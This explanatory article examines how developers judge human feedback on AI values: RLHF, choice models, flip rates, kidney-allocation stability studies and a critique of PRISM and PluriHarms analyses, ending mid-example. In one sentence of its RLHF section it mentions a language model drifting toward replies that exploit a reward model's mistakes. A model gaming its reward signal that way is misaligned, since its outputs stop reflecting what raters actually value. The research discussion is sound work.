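# Judging feedback from people about their values and norms: reliability, disagreement and the weight of observed behaviour

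## What feedback about values is and how it can mislead

Companies that build AI systems such as chatbots need to know what people want from those systems and what people think the systems ought to do. This is very hard to write down as a set of rules, but people can often recognise a good reply when they see one. Developers therefore show people a system's output, collect their judgements, and use them to train or adjust the system. Feedback here means anything a person expresses about what they value or approve of, such as a rating, a comparison, a survey answer, a thumbs-up or a written comment.

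Feedback about values is noisy. People contradict themselves, read the same question in different ways, reward flattery and sometimes act against what they say. A system trained on their answers picks up these faults along with the values, so somebody has to judge the feedback before relying on it. The methods for judging it come largely from survey research, psychology and statistics.

### Forms of feedback and of behaviour

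In a rating, a person scores one output, for instance from 1 to 10. In a comparison, the person sees two outputs and picks the better one or calls a tie. *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (2025) defines both, and notes that comparisons are widespread because researchers assume that people find relative judgements easier than absolute scores. But a person who finds both outputs terrible may still pick one, and the record then shows only which one they preferred. People can also correct an output, demonstrate what they wanted, or explain themselves in a comment. *Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* (Metz, Lindner and colleagues, 2024) surveys 141 papers and argues that the pairwise comparisons common in training language models (the text-producing systems behind chatbots) give people a very limited way to communicate.

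Users of a product also give feedback during a conversation, without filling in a form. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (2025) sorts this feedback into praise and four kinds of negative response: the user rephrases the request, says the reply was wrong, says so and explains how to fix it, or asks for information the reply left out. Rephrasing is a borderline case because the user tries again without expressing an opinion. That makes it closer to observed behaviour, which is what a person does when nobody has asked for an opinion.

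Observed behaviour includes clicking, buying, editing an answer and coming back the next day. Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, shows programmers suggestions that they accept by pressing Tab. The model that makes these suggestions handles over 400 million requests a day, and Cursor trains it on which suggestions people accept and reject. For another model, Composer, Cursor tracks whether edits stay in the code and whether users send a dissatisfied follow-up.

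A stated preference is one a person reports, while a revealed preference is one an observer infers from the person's choices. Choices have the advantage that politeness does not distort them. As *Learning through Discernment* (2026) points out, a customer who politely gives up still does not buy anything. But the same paper calls behaviour a biased signal in its own right, and Lazar, Thorburn and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models, and LLM-Based Agents*, give two reasons to agree. People choose only among the options they notice, with whatever self-control they have at that moment. Some values also hardly ever show up in choices. A person may want public debate to support democracy, for example, but no single click expresses that.

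### How feedback trains a system

Feedback usually reaches a trained system through reinforcement learning from human feedback, which Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) describe from a statistician's point of view in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. Raters, the people whose feedback a developer collects for a dataset, read two replies to the same request and pick one. The developer then uses those choices to train a second model, the reward model, which gives each reply to a request a single score. Training adjusts the reward model so that the replies raters picked tend to score higher than the ones they rejected. Next, the language model writes many new replies, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring replies more likely. A penalty keeps the language model close to its starting point, because it could otherwise drift towards replies that exploit the reward model's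 mistakes.

Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, find three assumptions in this procedure: that each rater has a preference about the reply, that the task captures it, and that combining the answers of raters who disagree recovers the true signal. They think researchers have worked hard on combining answers but have mostly assumed that the answers are preferences. They do not claim that the assumptions always fail. Raters probably do have stable views when one reply is clearly better than the other, but the assumptions are doubtful in abstract and value-laden cases.

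### An invented case

Suppose a developer is deciding whether an assistant should point out ethical problems in a user's plan when the user has not asked. In a typical request, a shopkeeper asks for an email announcing a "last chance" sale and mentions that the same sale will run again next month. Reply A contains the email and a sentence warning that customers may feel cheated, while Reply B contains only the email. Paid raters have scored replies like these from 1 to 10 and compared them in pairs, and users have left comments. Usage logs record whether users delete the warning, ask for a new version or return to the product later.

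Before looking at any numbers, the developer has to decide whether the question is about a personal preference, a moral judgement or a norm. The shopkeeper may want emails without commentary, which is a personal preference. The shopkeeper may also think it wrong to tell customers that a sale is the last one when it is not. That is a moral judgement, which does not depend on what anybody likes. A norm is a rule that people in a group expect one another to follow. In many offices, for example, people expect a colleague who spots a problem in a plan to mention it. One person can hold all three, and they can conflict.

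Norms are easy to miss in a survey because they depend on what people believe about each other. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Norms* (2011) distinguishes what a person thinks people ought to do from what that person believes others think people ought to do, and reports that often only the belief about others affects behaviour. It describes interviews in which every landlord was willing to rent to an unmarried couple, but they estimated that only half of other landlords would. A developer who asked those landlords only for their own views would have learned little about the norm they thought existed.

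*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) observes that raters who compare replies typically judge how well each one meets a criterion such as helpfulness or harmlessness, rather than reporting which they would want as users. A rater may pick reply A because the guidelines emphasize honesty, yet prefer reply B for their own use. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026) criticizes the field for rarely dealing explicitly with the difference between values and preferences. Its example is InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model whose raters considered whether replies were helpful, honest and harmless. Training then reduced their feedback to a single reward signal.

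### Reliability and validity

Reliability is how consistently a repeated measurement gives the same result. Validity is how well a measurement captures what it is meant to capture. *Measurement and Fairness* (Jacobs and Wallach, 2019) uses a person's height to show that a measurement can be reliable without being valid. Each reading from a ruler equals the true height plus an error. If this is random error, which varies from reading to reading and falls on both sides of zero, the average of many readings approaches the true height. On dating websites, men and women both over-report their height, men more often and by more, so the average of ten thousand profiles is very stable but too high. This is shared bias, which pushes many people's answers the same way and stays in the average however many people answer.

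In the shopkeeper case, suppose that 95 of 100 raters choose reply A, and the same 95 choose it again a month later. The result is highly reliable. But if the guidelines told raters to reward ethical awareness, the figure mostly measures how well they followed the guidelines, whereas the developer wanted to know what users would welcome. Agreement is some evidence of reliability, but it does not establish validity. As Harvey, Koenecke and Kizilcec (2026) point out in *Data Annotation as Measurement*, raters can agree while all misunderstanding the concept, or while all following an ambiguous instruction in the same way.

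Developers often do not even publish evidence of how reliable the feedback they collect is. *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (2026) cites a review of major papers on reinforcement learning from human feedback. The review found that most of the papers' methods sections give no statistics on agreement between raters.

### Why two answers differ

Suppose reply A gets two scores, an 8 and a 4, either from one rater at different times or from two people. It helps to distinguish five possible explanations for the difference.

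The gap may be random error, for example because the rater was tired, skipped a line or pressed the wrong key. The rater may even have had no opinion, since people often answer to be cooperative or to avoid looking ignorant. In a dataset that Ghafouri and colleagues examined, one rater scored the same exchange of greetings 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions.

The two answers may differ because the rater changed their mind. Perhaps a friend lost money to a false offer in the meantime, and the rater now thinks differently about warnings. Both answers were then accurate when given, and their average, 6, may be a rating the rater never believed. Jacobs and Wallach make the same allowance for height, since adults shrink as they age and two careful measurements taken decades apart can differ without either being wrong.

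Two people may also have read the question differently. Ghafouri and colleagues give the example of "helpful", which can mean informative to one rater, emotionally supportive to another and actionable to a third. In the shopkeeper case, one rater might take "should point out problems" to mean in every reply, and another only when the harm is serious. They could agree completely about the sale email and still score it four points apart. Asking each of them again will not reveal this, because each applies the same reading every time.

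Raters also disagree because they hold different values. One rater thinks that candour comes first, while another thinks that adults are entitled to run their shops without comment from software. Both understood the question and paid attention, so more careful data collection will not remove the disagreement. A developer who treats it as noise is in effect choosing to ignore one rater's view.

Unlike other ways feedback can mislead, shared bias produces agreement within a single group of raters. It becomes visible only when answers given under different conditions are compared. For example, raters who know that their employer will read the scores may give reply A an 8, while anonymous users give it a 4.

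The explanations matter because the remedies differ. Raters who ignore instructions need retraining or feedback, while ambiguous instructions need rewriting. Harvey and colleagues drew up a similar list for data labelling in general, based on 132 publications and ten interviews. Their list also includes items with too little information to settle the answer, as when the shopkeeper never says whether the sale will be repeated and raters have to guess. They cite research on managers who treated every case of low agreement as rater error, rejected the work and declined to pay for it. If the instructions were ambiguous, this punishes the raters and leaves the instructions uncorrected.

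### The logistic choice model

To estimate anything from noisy choices, an analyst needs a model of how a preference turns into a choice. The preference in such a model is latent: the analyst assumes that it lies behind the answers and estimates it, but never sees it directly. Let uA and uB stand for how much a rater values replies A and B. The logistic choice model, which for pairs also goes by the name of the Bradley-Terry model, gives the probability that the rater picks A:

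P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β(uA − uB)))

Here exp is the exponential function, and β is the choice precision, which measures how closely choices follow the latent preference. At β = 0 the rater picks each reply half the time, and as β grows, the rater picks the better reply more consistently. If A has an advantage of 1, the rater picks it 73% of the time at β = 1 and 95% of the time at β = 3.

| Advantage of A (uA − uB) | β = 0 | β = 0.5 | β = 1 | β = 3 |
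|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 50% | 56% | 62% | 82% |
| 1 | 50% | 62% | 73% | 95% |
| 2 | 50% | 73% | 88% | 99.8% |

The table lists 73% twice, for an advantage of 1 at β = 1 and for an advantage of 2 at β = 0.5. One rater's choices reveal only the product of the advantage and β, so a mild preference applied carefully looks the same as a strong preference applied carelessly. The choices also depend only on the difference between uA and uB. Adding 10 to both would not change the percentages, so comparisons cannot show whether both replies are good or both are bad.

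Standard reward-model training sets β to 1 in this formula for every rater and looks for the scores that make the raters' actual choices most probable. Liu and colleagues describe a common extension that gives each rater a separate β. They note that this assumes a rater is equally precise on every subject, although a person can be much more dependable on some kinds of request than on others.

β describes only one of the five explanations, random error. A change of mind changes uA and uB, and raters who read the question differently or hold different values need separate u's. Shared bias is worse, because collecting more answers makes the developer surer of the wrong conclusion. In an invented example, people slightly prefer the email without the warning, so uA − uB = −0.5, and at β = 1 they should pick reply A 38% of the time. If the wish to look principled adds 1 to the value of A in every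 rater's answers, the difference becomes +0.5 and reply A wins 62% of the comparisons. With 100 independent answers, the standard error of that percentage, its typical error from chance, is about 5 points. With 10,000 it is about half a point.

An analyst can add a bias term to the formula but cannot estimate its size from these comparisons, because a true preference of −0.5 with a bias of 1 predicts the same choices as a true preference of +0.5 with no bias. To tell the two apart, the analyst needs evidence from people who had no reason to look principled, such as logs of what users did with the warning.

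## Testing whether a person gives the same answer twice

Random error is the easiest of these faults to measure, because a developer can ask the same person the same question again. If a rater picks reply A on Monday and reply B on Thursday, at least one of the choices is a poor guide to any lasting preference. Developers need to plan the repeated questions in advance, though. Ghafouri and colleagues point out that raters in the most widely used preference datasets rarely see the same output twice, so nobody can check their consistency afterwards.

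### Checks to build into a collection

A developer can add six checks to an ordinary rating task.

| Check | What the developer does | What a bad result suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated item | Asks the same question again in a later session | Random error, a change of mind or no settled opinion |
| Reworded item | Asks for the same judgement in different words | Answers that depend on the wording |
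| Swapped order | Shows the same two replies with left and right exchanged | A habit of picking one position |
| Several items on one value | Asks about different cases that turn on the same value | No coherent position on that value |
| "Don't know" option | Lets raters decline to answer | Frequent use points to missing opinions or an unclear question |
| Attention check | Includes an item with only one acceptable answer | A rater who is not reading |

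Ghafouri and colleagues recommend repeating 5% to 8% of each rater's items, in a different session where possible and with at least 20 other items in between, so that the rater does not simply remember the earlier answer. Repeating 5% of 10,000 ratings at $0.50 each adds only $250 to a $5,000 budget. They also recommend at least 15 to 20 repeats per rater, which is enough to expose somebody who answers at random but gives only a rough estimate of one person's flip rate. If the true rate is 15%, the standard error with 20 repeats is 8 percentage points. With 50 such raters, and therefore 1,000 repeats, the standard error of their average flip rate falls to about 1 point.

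A reworded item must mean the same thing as the original. Ghafouri and colleagues accept "Is this response helpful?" and "Does this response assist the user effectively?" as a pair. They reject pairing "accurate" with "accurate and complete" because completeness is an extra criterion. In the shopkeeper case, the developer could ask in one session whether the assistant should include the warning, and in another whether it should leave the warning out. A rater who says yes both times is probably agreeing with whatever the developer suggests.

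Swapping the order of the two replies when repeating a comparison can reveal that a rater always clicks the one on the left. Such a rater looks perfectly consistent if the order stays the same, but contradicts every earlier choice when the developer swaps the replies.

Asking several questions about one value gives weaker evidence of a person's consistency than repeating the same question. Suppose a rater wants the assistant to warn about a false "last chance" sale but not about a countdown timer that secretly restarts. The rater may have no real position on misleading customers, or may see a difference between the cases that the developer overlooked.

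Ghafouri and colleagues cite survey research in which adding a "don't know" option greatly changed the distribution of answers, and they advise developers not to penalise raters for choosing it. Raters in a hurry can also use it to skip hard questions, so developers should record who chooses it and on which items.

Attention checks are the crudest of the six. In *PluriHarms*, Li, Mire and colleagues (2026) asked people to score how harmful requests to an AI assistant would be, and hid three items among the requests that told the rater to answer within a certain range, such as 40 to 60. They dropped the 8 of 108 participants who failed any of these checks.

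None of these checks catches a rater who consistently interprets the question differently from how the developer intended. Someone who takes "helpful" to mean informative will favour the more informative email every time, whichever order the emails appear in, and will also pass the attention checks. To find such people, Ghafouri and colleagues suggest interviewing raters about how they understood the criteria and using differential item functioning analysis, which tests whether groups with otherwise similar views answer a particular item differently. The checks also miss biases that raters share, such as wanting to look principled, because these usually persist from one session to the next.

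### From the flip rate to the error rate

The flip rate, f, is the share of repeated questions that a person answers differently the second time. It is higher than the error rate of a single answer, because a mistake on either occasion produces a flip. Suppose that a rater has a settled preference between two replies, and that each answer has the same chance e of going against it, whatever happened on the other occasion. The two answers differ when exactly one of them is an error. The chance that only the earlier answer is wrong is e(1 − e), and the chance that only the later one is wrong is the same, so

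f = 2e(1 − e)

Solving for e, and assuming that the rater is right more often than wrong, gives

e = (1 − √(1 − 2f)) / 2

| Flip rate f | 5% | 10% | 15% | 20% | 30% | 40% | 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error rate e | 2.6% | 5.3% | 8.2% | 11.3% | 18.4% | 27.6% | 50% |

A flip rate of 15% implies that about 8% of answers are errors. In the logistic choice model, a rater errs 8% of the time when β multiplied by the advantage of the better reply is about 2.4. We can estimate only that product from the flip rate, as from choices in general, not β itself.

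The formula fails when the errors are not independent. Raters who remember and repeat their earlier answer, or who misread a question the same way twice, flip too rarely, so the estimate of e is too low. A change of mind makes the estimate too high, because the formula counts the flip as an error.

Pooling easy and hard questions also makes the estimated error rate too low. Suppose a rater never errs on half of the questions and errs 20% of the time on the rest, for an average error rate of 10%. The flip rates are 0% and 32%, which average 16%, and the formula converts 16% into an error rate of only 8.8%. In general, the average flip rate equals 2ē(1 − ē) − 2Var(e), where ē is the average error rate and Var(e) is the variance of the error rate across questions. Any variation in difficulty therefore makes raters look more accurate than they are.

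A bigger problem is that very different people can have the same flip rate. Suppose a rater has firm views on 70% of the questions and tosses a coin for the other 30%. Half of the coin tosses flip, so the overall flip rate is again 15%. The formula would give an error rate of 8% on every question, although the rater makes no errors on most of them and has no opinion on the rest. Asking each question more than twice helps, because this rater's flips will be concentrated on the questions they have no opinion about.

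No value of e produces a flip rate above 50%. A higher rate means something systematic is reversing the answers, such as a person's habit of clicking on the left when the developer has swapped the replies' positions.

Scores on a scale require a different calculation because two scores rarely match exactly. If each score equals the rater's latent score plus an independent error with standard deviation σ, the difference between two scores has a standard deviation of σ√2. So if the differences have a standard deviation of 20 points, the error in each score has a standard deviation of about 14 points. For a developer who only wants a cut-off on a 100-point scale, Ghafouri and colleagues suggest treating gaps of up to 15 points as consistent and gaps above 30 as inconsistent.

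### Answers without a settled preference

In 1964 the political scientist Philip Converse published a study of how people answer the same political questions at different times. Ghafouri and colleagues report that the correlation between a person's answers was so low on several issues that many respondents seemed to be answering at random, like the coin-tossing rater. An answer of this kind, from someone who has no opinion on the matter, is called a non-attitude. Later research found that non-attitudes do not predict behaviour or fit with the person's related views. Even well-informed people give them when they have never thought about the question. This is a concern for AI developers because few people have considered whether an email assistant should comment on the ethics of a sale.

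A different tradition in psychology holds that people have some basis for their answers but form the preference on the spot. Paul Slovic called this the construction of preference in a 1995 article. As evidence, people will choose option A over option B and then give B the higher numerical rating. They also choose differently when given equivalent descriptions, such as a "90% survival rate" and a "10% mortality rate". The political scientist John Zaller gave a similar account of opinion on political issues, in which people hold a range of considerations and their answer depends on which of these are on their mind at the time. A rater who has just read about consumer fraud may think of the cheated customers and want the warning. After an hour of undoing autocorrect's changes, the same rater may think mainly about intrusive software and prefer no warning.

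The flip-rate formula can also mislead when preferences are constructed. Someone who picks reply A in 75% of contexts will flip 2 × 0.75 × 0.25 = 37.5% of the time, which the formula converts to an error rate of 25%. But the answers it counts as errors may rest on considerations the person cares about. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that this person has a weak preference for A and that training on it can be defensible. When someone has a non-attitude, collecting more answers will not reveal a preference, because there is none.

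### Ten sessions of kidney choices

Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024), in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, measured how often people change their answer when asked the same moral question again. Participants read about two fictional patients who both needed a kidney and chose which should receive the only one available. The patients differed in features such as the years of life they would gain and the number of people who depended on them. Participants were to judge 60 pairs per session in ten sessions over two weeks. Six pairs, three designed to be easy and three to be controversial, appeared in every session. The researchers shuffled the patients' positions and the order of the features to make the repeats harder to recognise. They also included two attention checks per session, in which a transplant would shorten one patient's life.

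They ran the experiment twice, with 30 recruits and then 82, and analysed those who gave at least half of the answers, 19 people in the first study and 52 in the second. In the larger study, people gave their own usual answer at least 99% of the time on the easy pairs and 86% to 88% of the time on the controversial ones. Individuals ranged from 50%, which is no better than a coin toss, to 100%. Five of the 52 gave the same answer every time on all six pairs.

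These percentages are closer to an error rate than to a flip rate, because Boerstler and colleagues count how often a person's answers match that person's more frequent choice. If that choice is the true preference, the remaining 12% to 14% estimates e. The chance that two of a person's answers differ is higher, roughly 19% after allowing for the large differences between people. The paper's abstract reports instability of 10% to 18%, a somewhat wider range than the 10% to 14% in the results for the four pairs that really divided participants.

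Haste does not seem to explain the switching. On all three controversial pairs, people took longer when they departed from their usual choice, for example 13.7 seconds on average against 9.1. Complexity does not explain it well either. One of the easy pairs differed on all five features, just like the controversial pairs, and people were still 99% stable on it.

Close calls better explain why people change their answers. Boerstler and colleagues fitted a Bradley-Terry model to each person's choices to estimate how much weight the person gave to each feature, then calculated how far apart the two patients scored under those weights. On the controversial pairs, people with a wider gap between the patients gave the same answer more consistently (the correlation between gap and consistency was 0.43), as the logistic choice model predicts. Some of this correlation may be an artefact of the method,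 because the weights were estimated partly from the same answers.

People who find two patients equally deserving may choose a different one when asked again, without any inconsistency in their values. Close choices like these also reveal the most about how a person trades one consideration off against another, so a developer who drops such questions loses that information.

The researchers also trained a separate predictive model on each person's choices in each session, and compared the models' predictions for every possible pair of patients. In the larger study, two models of the same person agreed on 80% of pairs on average, only slightly more than the 73% for models of different people. Some of the disagreement between models of the same person is modelling error, because models of a simulated person who always followed fixed rules still agreed only 89% of the time.

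These results come from small online samples, mostly from the United States, and the choices were hypothetical. The studies covered only one type of decision, and each excluded more than a third of its recruits for answering too few questions. A larger study of kidney choices followed in 2025. Even so, the gap between 99% on easy pairs and about 87% on controversial ones is large. It suggests that a developer should repeat difficult questions, because repeating easy ones would make raters look more consistent than they are.

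### Four kinds of answer in ratings of AI systems

Ghafouri and colleagues bring these ideas to feedback about AI. They sort raters' answers into four kinds, each with its own remedy.

| Kind of answer | What lies behind it | Recommended treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | No preference; the rater answers because the task requires it | Exclude it or give it less weight |
| Constructed preference | A preference the rater assembles on the spot | Improve the question and interpret the answer with caution |
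| Measurement artifact | Inattention, or confusion about the task or scale | Fix the task or screen the raters |
| Genuine preference | A real attitude, though perhaps not a fully settled one | Train on it, and represent disagreement between people |

They then look for these kinds of answer in two existing datasets. The first is from *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024), in which people around the world conversed with 21 language models and rated each reply on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect", which the software recorded as a score from 1 to 100. The second is the harm dataset from Li and colleagues, in which 100 people each scored the same 150 requests from 0 to 100.

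Neither PRISM nor PluriHarms was designed to test whether a person gives the same answer twice, so Ghafouri and colleagues used software to find pairs of prompts with similar meanings that the same person had rated. They counted a pair as inconsistent if its scores differed by at least 15 points, which was true of 136 of 683 pairs in PRISM (20%) and 240 of 673 in PluriHarms (36%).

Both percentages are hard to take at face value. The prompts were identical in all but one of the 136 PRISM pairs, but the replies were identical in only 65. In the other 71, the rater was scoring different replies, which is a good reason to give different scores. The PluriHarms figure comes from seven pairs of requests, and the researchers judge that four of those pairs differ in how harmful they are. Only about 80 of the 240 gaps come from the three pairs they consider equivalent.

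The size of the PRISM sample is also unclear. An appendix lists 43,933 similar pairs, not 683, at the same similarity threshold, and 55% of them are inconsistent. That rate barely changes as the threshold rises from 0.6 to 1.0 (an exact match). But the PRISM interface showed up to four replies to each opening prompt, so many of these pairs may again be different replies to the same prompt.

The strictest test in PRISM uses only cases in which the rater, prompt, reply and model were all the same. There are 44 such cases, with scores between 15 and 90 points apart and an average gap of 35. Ghafouri and colleagues classify 25 as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences, 4 as measurement artifacts and 1 as a genuine but unsettled preference. Their main example of a non-attitude is the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?", which one rater scored 10, 50 and 100. Their example of a constructed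 preference is a noncommittal answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model. One rater scored it 87 and 54, perhaps because it seemed balanced one time and evasive the other. In one of the measurement artifacts, the reply only repeated the user's question, and the rater scored it 47 and 1.

These cases show that large contradictions happen, but not how often, because Ghafouri and colleagues picked the 44 for having scores that were far apart. They acknowledge that this rules out an estimate of how common non-attitudes are. They also classified the cases by judgement, asking among other things whether the content was generic and whether anyone could plausibly have a preference about it. All 18 cases with generic content were classified as non-attitudes, largely because generic content was one of the sorting criteria. The researchers nevertheless see this pattern as support for their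 categories.

Raters may have seen the identical replies side by side rather than at different times. After the opening turn, Kirk and colleagues showed two replies from the same model together, and these could have been the same. The scores for the greeting may also have depended on the other replies on the screen. A plain "Hi there!" could look poor next to a warmer reply and excellent next to a broken one. In that case the rater had a preference, but it was relative to the alternatives.

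The evidence on wording is better. One researcher judged three pairs of prompts in PluriHarms to be equivalent. Across 281 comparisons of a rater's scores for the two prompts in a pair, 71% were within 15 points and 17% were more than 30 points apart. One rater gave 100 to one request for ways to override a nuclear reactor's safety systems and 0 to the other. Whether the reactor prompts are equivalent is debatable, since the average score across all raters fell from 80 to 65 between the two versions. Many raters apparently saw a difference, or reacted to the wording in the same way.

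For a pair of questions about finding weaknesses in software, the average scores were almost equal, at 48 and 49, yet 22% of raters gave scores more than 30 points apart. These differences cancelled out in the averages, as random errors would. For two harmless questions about executives at a bank, only 5% of raters were that inconsistent. As in the kidney example, people were much more consistent when the answer was obvious.

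Ghafouri and colleagues also argue that inconsistent raters are more lenient, which would bias harm ratings downward. For each rater and each theme, such as privacy, they divide the variance of the rater's scores within the theme by the variance expected from a random selection of the same number of that rater's scores. A ratio near 1 means that the scores within the theme are as scattered as a random selection. Raters with ratios below the median gave harm scores 13 points higher on average than raters above it, and the correlation between the ratio and the average harm score was −0.65. If they are right, averaging over more raters would not remove the bias.

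But this ratio does not involve asking anyone the same question twice. Li and colleagues chose requests that range from benign to clearly harmful, and human scores rose with the intended level of harm. A rater who notices that one privacy request is innocent and another is dangerous will therefore have a higher ratio than someone who scores everything about privacy as dangerous. So the correlation may only mean that stricter raters draw fewer distinctions within a theme. To show that inconsistent raters are lenient, the researchers would need to measure inconsistency by repeating questions.

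The paper's most striking result also relies on this ratio: filtering out inconsistent raters flips the majority verdict on harm for 18.6% of prompts. The researchers simulated this by repeatedly drawing five raters per prompt and counting a score above 50 as a vote for "harmful". Compared with drawing from all raters, drawing only from the low-ratio half changed the verdict on 17 prompts, and drawing only from the high-ratio half changed it on 11. Seventeen of 150 prompts is 11.3%, while 17 and 11 together make 18.7%. The paper gives no denominator for 18.6%, so the figure may combine the two comparisons. Small panels also change their verdicts easily on borderline requests, and the simulation did not test a randomly chosen half of the raters to show how many flips to expect by chance. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering would improve a reward model.

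### Objections and replies

Ghafouri and colleagues answer six objections to their position, the simplest being that the raters were not paying attention. They reply that inconsistencies persist among people who passed the attention checks and did well on unambiguous items. The PluriHarms data partly supports them. After the exclusions, raters gave clearly harmful requests an average of 92 and clearly benign ones an average of 7, so they were not clicking at random. But the median participant took 65 minutes, and someone could pass three checks in that time without reading all 150 requests carefully.

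Noise models can give each rater a separate β or each item its own error rate. Ghafouri and colleagues acknowledge this, but argue that the four kinds of answer need different treatment and not just more parameters. The coin-tossing rater supports their argument, because a model that spreads errors evenly would infer a preference from questions on which the rater has none. They also argue that standard models cope badly with error that leans towards leniency, but this claim depends on the doubtful ratio.

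Ghafouri and colleagues accept that human feedback may come to matter less as developers turn to automatically checkable tasks and synthetic data, but they note that safety training, personalisation and evaluation still rely on human judgement. Replacing human raters with AI ones does not avoid the problem of unreliable answers either. Developers validate AI judges by comparing them with people, and agreement does not validate a judge if the people had no real opinion on the question.

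The remaining objections are practical. One is that current training methods may work well enough because errors average out over many ratings. Ghafouri and colleagues reply that averaging removes random error but not error that depends on wording or context. Another is that the problem may be rare in real datasets, and they concede that nobody yet knows how common it is or how much it harms the finished systems. The last is cost. They estimate that a full programme of retests, reworded items and interviews adds at least 50% to the price of a dataset, which few developers would pay routinely. A small set of repeats costs about a tenth of that and would give a developer a flip rate for its own raters and questions.

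## Telling a change of mind from random error

Suppose that in March a rater prefers the email with the warning, and in May the email without it. If the difference is random error, the developer should average the answers and collect more of them. If the rater has thought about the question and changed their mind, the developer should use the May answer. If the rater was tired of the task by May and clicking through it, the March answer is the better guide. The switch is the same in all three cases, so the developer has to look at the order of the answers and often at the reasons behind them.

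### Kidney choices over several sessions

Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, ran a larger version of the kidney experiment by Boerstler and colleagues. The fictional patients now differed on up to eight features, such as years on the waiting list and past violent crimes. Participants were asked to judge 60 pairs of patients in each of five sessions, about two days apart. Six pairs appeared twice in every session. They ranged from easy pairs, in which most features favoured the same patient, to pairs in which each patient had four advantages. Of the 1,410 people who took part, only 132 gave valid answers in all five sessions. The analysis covers the 404 who gave valid answers in at least three.

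The researchers measured response stability in the same way as Boerstler and colleagues:

RS = (times the person made their more frequent choice) / (times the person judged the pair)

On average, people departed from their more frequent choice 6% to 20% of the time, depending on the pair. Like the earlier figures, these are closer to error rates than to flip rates, which would be 11% and 32% if everyone departed equally often. The measure also overstates the stability of the most erratic people. Someone who makes a choice six times by tossing a coin will make their more frequent choice 66% of the time on average, so they will look 66% stable instead of 50%.

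People again changed their answers more often on close calls. This time the researchers estimated each person's weights only from the pairs that did not repeat, so the pattern does not come from using the same answers twice. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) reports a similar pattern among ten people who repeated their comparisons of AI replies after three days. They were much less consistent where they had originally called one reply "slightly better" than where they had called it "much better".

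Model stability measures whether a person's whole way of deciding has shifted. Keswani and colleagues fitted a logistic model to each person's answers in each session, then used the models from two sessions to predict the person's choices on 10,000 random pairs:

MS = (p_obs − p_exp) / (1 − p_exp)

Here p_obs is the share of pairs on which the two models predict the same choice, and p_exp is the share on which they would agree by chance. Model stability is 0.6 if they agree on 80% of pairs and would agree on 50% by chance, and it is 1 if they agree on every pair.

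A low agreement score does not prove that anyone changed their mind, because models fitted to 60 noisy answers will differ even if the person's weights stay the same. But random error should reduce agreement equally between any two sessions, whereas a gradual change should reduce it more between sessions further apart in time. Agreement did fall as the time between sessions grew, but the correlation was only −0.12, which suggests some real change among a lot of noise.

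The researchers then split people at the median of each measure, so half count as unstable on each one, however stable the whole sample is.

| Answers | Models | People | What happened over the sessions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable | Stable | 147 | Used few features and relied more and more on the most important one |
| Stable | Unstable | 49 | Also narrowed their focus, from a broader start |
| Unstable | Stable | 55 | Used many features throughout |
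| Unstable | Unstable | 153 | Used the most features and changed their weights the most |

For the last group, the paper reports a correlation of 0.74 between session number and "model shift", a measure of how much the weights have changed. But model shift is a running total of squared changes, so it can never go down, and it would rise even for someone with fixed weights and noisy answers.

Instability made people's answers harder to predict. Models trained on a person's own answers had an error rate 16 percentage points higher for people unstable on both measures than for people stable on both. The gap was 5 points for a small language model trained on everyone's pooled answers, but that model was less accurate for every group. Some of this error is unavoidable, because no model can predict random variation in a person's answers.

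For the group unstable on both measures, the error rate tended to grow with the time since training. This is a better sign of real change, because random answers alone would keep the error rate high but level. The trend was significant for models trained on three of the four sessions tested, but the rise was only a few percentage points.

### Fatigue or a settled view

The people with stable answers increasingly relied on the one feature that mattered most to them. They may have been tired and looked at fewer features to save effort, or practice may have taught them what they cared about, so that they stopped weighing the rest. Either cause would produce the same pattern of choices, but a developer who suspects fatigue should train on the early sessions, and one who believes that the views have settled should train on the late ones. Keswani and colleagues conclude that choices alone cannot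 show why people changed.

In their final survey, people who had finished all five sessions rated how much each feature had influenced them. Those with stable answers tended to rate more features as important than their choices suggested they were using. Someone who had deliberately settled on one consideration would probably have said so, so this slightly favours fatigue as the explanation. But the difference between groups was borderline (p = 0.05) and did not appear in people's rankings of the features or their written descriptions. People may also report considerations they think they should have used.

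The timing of the change could provide better evidence. Tiredness builds up during a session and fades with rest, but a settled view should survive a break. A developer can compare the last 20 answers of one session with the first 20 of the next. If the features the person had neglected affect their answers again two days later, the person was probably tired. Boredom with the whole task may last longer, so it would help to add a short session after a longer break.

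### A procedure for separating them

A developer can start by repeating some questions within a session as well as between sessions. Birnbaum and Bahra (2012), in *Separating response variability from structural inconsistency*, assume that a person's true preference stays the same within one block of questions. Two different answers in the same block must then involve an error, while between blocks the preference may also have changed. Let f_w be the flip rate within a session, f_b the flip rate between sessions, and c the chance that the preference has reversed between sessions. If it has not reversed, the answers differ with probability f_w. If it has, they differ with probability 1 − f_w. So

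f_b = (1 − c)f_w + c(1 − f_w)

c = (f_b − f_w) / (1 − 2f_w)

If people change their answer 10% of the time within a session and 26% of the time between sessions, the rate of real changes of mind, c, is 0.16 / 0.8, or 20%. Keswani and colleagues asked each repeated question twice per session, so their data would allow this calculation, but their stability measure pools all the answers.

The estimate of c will be too high if people remember their earlier answer from the same session, because f_w is then too low. Spacing the repeats further apart reduces the effect of memory but gives preferences more time to change. In an experiment on snack choices, *Value construction through sequential sampling explains serial dependencies in decision making* found that people were less likely to repeat a choice the more trials came in between. *MARTER* (Birnbaum and Wan, 2023) models preferences that drift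 over time, with random error added.

Next, the developer should look for a trend. Suppose two raters, Mina and Tom, compare the shopkeeper's emails once a week for eight weeks. Email A is the one with the warning.

| Week | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mina | A | A | A | A | A | A | B | B |
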